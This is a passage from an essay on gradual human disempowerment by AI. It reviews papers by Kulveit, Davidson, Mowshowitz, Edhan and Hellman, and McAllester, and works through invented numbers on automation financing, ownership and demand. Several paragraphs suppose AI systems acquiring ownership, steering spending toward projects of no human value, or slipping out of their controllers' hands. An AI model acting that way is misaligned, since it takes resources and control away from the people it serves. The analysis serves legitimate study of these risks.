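*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader argument of the same kind. Economies have served people partly because they needed people to work and make decisions, and that reason weakens as AI takes over both roles. The process doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that plots against anyone. The paper describes similar changes in culture and government, which could reinforce the economic one.

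The economic loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people stay rich, and may get much richer, but direct a shrinking share of what the economy produces. In an absolute loss, richer buyers outbid people for things they need to live, such as land and energy.

The person in the table who saves 25 percent suffers a relative loss, because their wealth grows tenfold while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If factories can make as many phones and medicines as anyone wants, this person can live ten times better than before and may not mind owning a tiny part of the world.

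For goods in fixed supply, the relative loss becomes an absolute one. If investors always hold the same fraction of their wealth in land, its price rises 10,000-fold along with their wealth, because the amount of land is fixed. Someone with ten times as much money can buy only a thousandth as much land as before. People who already own their home and a field are much safer, as long as they don't have to sell and can pay any taxes on the land. Today's phone buyers face a mild version of this when data centres outbid them for memory chips, but factories can eventually make more memory.

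### Where the income goes

The researcher Tom Davidson replied to the paper in what he calls rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025). He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he argues that if AIs earn no wages either, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, companies can quickly make more computers to run them, and competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. A government could also tax AI wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

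Davidson also sees no reason why competition would lead AIs to own capital for themselves. A person can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible, without any check-ins. He therefore expects economic power to become concentrated among a few people, which would still be bad, but doesn't expect everyone to lose it. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

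Kulveit replied that owning something on paper may not mean controlling it. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king long ago lost the power to decide how to spend it. The example is clever but may not support his case. Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded, and later kings gave way with that in mind, so, as another commenter pointed out, English kings didn't lose their powers through a drift that nobody noticed.

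Kulveit's practical objections are stronger. An ordinary investor may struggle to own a fair share of a fast-changing economy, because the most valuable companies may be new or closed to the public. In the same discussion, someone answering on his behalf noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to go public, but the gains from its growth so far have gone to earlier investors. Davidson answered that such barriers favour the people who are allowed to invest over everyone else, including AIs. That seems right, but it offers most households little reassurance.

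Property rights also depend on the state. Davidson pointed out that this is already true, but someone who loses their savings today can usually still work. If nobody would hire them, losing their savings could leave them with nothing, much like the boatmen and labourers of 1974.

AIs could also become owners if the law allowed it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which robots become legal persons in 2030. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and share prices come to reflect industries in which robots serve robots. Spending still determines what the economy makes, but robots do most of the spending.

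*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the objection that corporations run by AIs and owned by humans would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automating work will flow somewhere in any case, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political. A human owner at least has a reason to stop the AI from spending the company's assets on its own whims. This is a sensible argument for keeping people as owners, though it assumes owners can tell what the AI is spending money on.

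Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that even if each AI obeys its user and developer, people will voluntarily hand over more and more power, and AIs will control a growing share of real resources. He doubts humans would survive this for long. Davidson's notes describe a more detailed route to a similar result. People might come to think it fine for an AI to spend some of its time and resources on projects of no value to anyone, such as making paperclips. Those who objected would use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their part of the economy would shrink. Davidson considers this possible but not the most likely outcome.

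Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, with AI's help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that all these accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose control. A financial crash or a ban could interrupt this and give people a chance to reconsider. In Critch's story, though, people notice the problem and still can't act, because they have come to depend on the firms for food and other basic needs.

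### When automation can pay for itself

Automated firms can keep expanding only if somebody finances their investment. Today some of that money comes from workers' savings, for example through pension funds. If automation reduced wages too quickly, it could cut off part of its own finance. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when losing workers' savings would no longer hold back expansion.

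Their model has three sources of income: ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, human labour, and "artificial labour". Artificial labour does the work of people, but firms can build it, own it and accumulate it like machines. The economy reaches "breakaway" when the saving from capital and artificial labour covers the investment needed to maintain the automated system and keep automating. If Y is income, σ is the share of it that the recipients save, and I is the investment needed, the condition is

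σ(capital) × Y(capital) + σ(AI) × Y(AI) ≥ I

The following numbers are invented. Owners save 40 percent of the income from capital and artificial labour, and workers save 10 percent of their wages. Continued automation needs an investment of 26.

| | At first | After 10 moves from people to AI | Same AI income, but output falls by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from capital | 30 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Income from artificial labour | 30 | 40 | 40 |
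| People's wages | 40 | 30 | 26.5 |
| Saving from capital and artificial labour | 24 | 28 | 27.4 |
| Saving from wages | 4 | 3 | 2.65 |
| Investment needed | 26 | 26 | 26 |

At first, saving from capital and artificial labour is 2 units short of what is needed, and workers' savings fill the gap. After 10 units of income move from people to artificial labour, that saving is 2 units more than needed, even though output has not risen. The third column shows that automation can pay for itself even while it makes the economy less productive, because it moves income from wages, which the breakaway condition excludes, to artificial labour, which it includes.

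Breakaway can also end, because the next tasks may be harder to automate than the last ones. In the simplest version of the model, automating the same additional share of tasks costs twice as much when 10 percent of tasks remain as when 20 percent do. If the investment needed rose from 26 to 29, a saving of 28 would no longer be enough. Breakaway lasts only if each further step increases saving by at least as much as it increases the cost.

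An economy can reach breakaway long before machines do all the work, and breakaway doesn't always make workers poorer. The effect on wages depends on how easily artificial labour can replace people. Suppose firms raise the ratio of AI to human labour by e percent when people become 1 percent more expensive relative to AI. If capital receives 30 percent of income, adding artificial labour raises total wages when e is below about 3.3 and lowers them when e is higher.

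Many jobs can also remain after AI can do most tasks, because a job stays with a person until AI can do all its core tasks. If every job had ten such tasks and AI could do 90 percent of all tasks, chosen at random, people would still fill about 65 percent of jobs. At 99 percent, they would fill fewer than 10 percent. Edhan and Hellman show that pay in the last remaining jobs may rise while total wages fall towards zero.

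After breakaway, workers can no longer slow automation by saving less. But breakaway is a condition on finance and doesn't determine whom the output serves. The model assumes that everything the economy produces is used, and it leaves out who owns what. Three economies with the incomes in the second column could look very different.

| Owners of capital and artificial labour | Consumption out of wages | Consumption out of capital and AI income | Total saving |
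|---|---|---|---|
| All households, equally | 27 | 42, spread evenly | 31 |
| A few families | 27 | 42, by those families | 31 |
| Funds that reinvest everything | 27 | 0 | 73 |

All three have reached breakaway. In the first, everyone shares the benefits of automation, so the loss of wages may hardly matter. In the second, most people live on shrinking wages while firms serve a few families. The third is closest to Critch's production web. It also grows fastest, at least for a while, so its owners would gain ground on the others.

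### What the owners want

An economy without human workers can still respond closely to what people buy. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes an economy in which people take no part in production or management. Its objective is to maximise what people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. The method comes from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed how to value things that consumers never buy.

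Suppose people will pay 20 for a car that takes one engine and other inputs worth 15, so an engine is worth 5. An engine factory that uses materials and land worth 6 per engine should close, and one that needs only 5 can stay open. With prices like these for every good, production is best when every working process just breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. A central planner and many profit-seeking firms would therefore end up with much the same production.

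In this economy, a circle of coal and iron production that never led to anything people bought would be worthless. If it used land that could grow food, it would run at a loss and shut down. A similar circle was profitable in von Neumann's economy because the owners there reinvest their profits and so pay for next year's coal, whereas McAllester's objective includes only what consumers buy. The choice between these two objectives depends on whoever controls the firms rather than on technology, unless the AI systems have slipped out of their control.

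McAllester acknowledges that weighting goods by price gives rich people more influence and suggests that market prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. He also warns that the process of adjusting production must stay aimed at consumption as the economy changes, a requirement that Critch's boards neglected.

Owners may also want wealth for its own sake. Economists model this by assuming that a person gets satisfaction from adding to their fortune as well as from consuming. In a simple version, an owner with income y chooses consumption c to maximise

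ln(c) + γ(y − c)

where ln is the natural logarithm, y − c is what the owner saves, and γ measures how much they value each unit added to their wealth. The best choice is c = 1/γ, whatever the income. If γ is 0.1, the owner consumes 10. With an income of 20 they save half of it, and with an income of 1,000 they save 99 percent.

If income shifts towards such owners, the economy's total saving rises. Edhan and Hellman cite a related 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero, in which saving depends on wealth and a shift of income towards capital can support a self-sustaining high level of capital. Their own model keeps saving rates fixed. If owners instead saved more as they got richer, breakaway would be easier to reach.

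Such owners would also change the demand collapse that Imas describes. In one of his examples, ten people own all the machines on an island, and each wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines replace all the workers, the island could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle. If the owners valued wealth for its own sake, they might order more machines, and the island would grow like Tugan-Baranovsky's economy. The hundred former workers would have nothing to spend in either case.

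In another example, Imas calculates that if wages fell nearly to zero, firms would have to invest more than half of output to prevent a slump. He thinks this is unrealistic unless firms have many more profitable investments to make. Firms that kept buying machines from each other could provide those investments, as long as their owners were content to keep accumulating wealth.

Even this economy serves human wants in Rothbard's broad sense of "serving", since the owners want to be rich and are getting richer. But that would not help anyone else, and the owners would compete with everyone else for land and energy without meaning them any harm.

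Who owns the firms matters as much as what the owners want. If wages disappeared and share ownership stayed as unequal as it is in the United States today, the bottom four fifths of earners would receive little more than a tenth of the profits, before any taxes or benefits. Imas suggests a public investment fund, like Alaska's, that would give everyone a stake in the growing income from capital. People would then have money to spend even if no firm needed their work. They would rely on AI systems to hand over the profits and on the state to keep distributing them.
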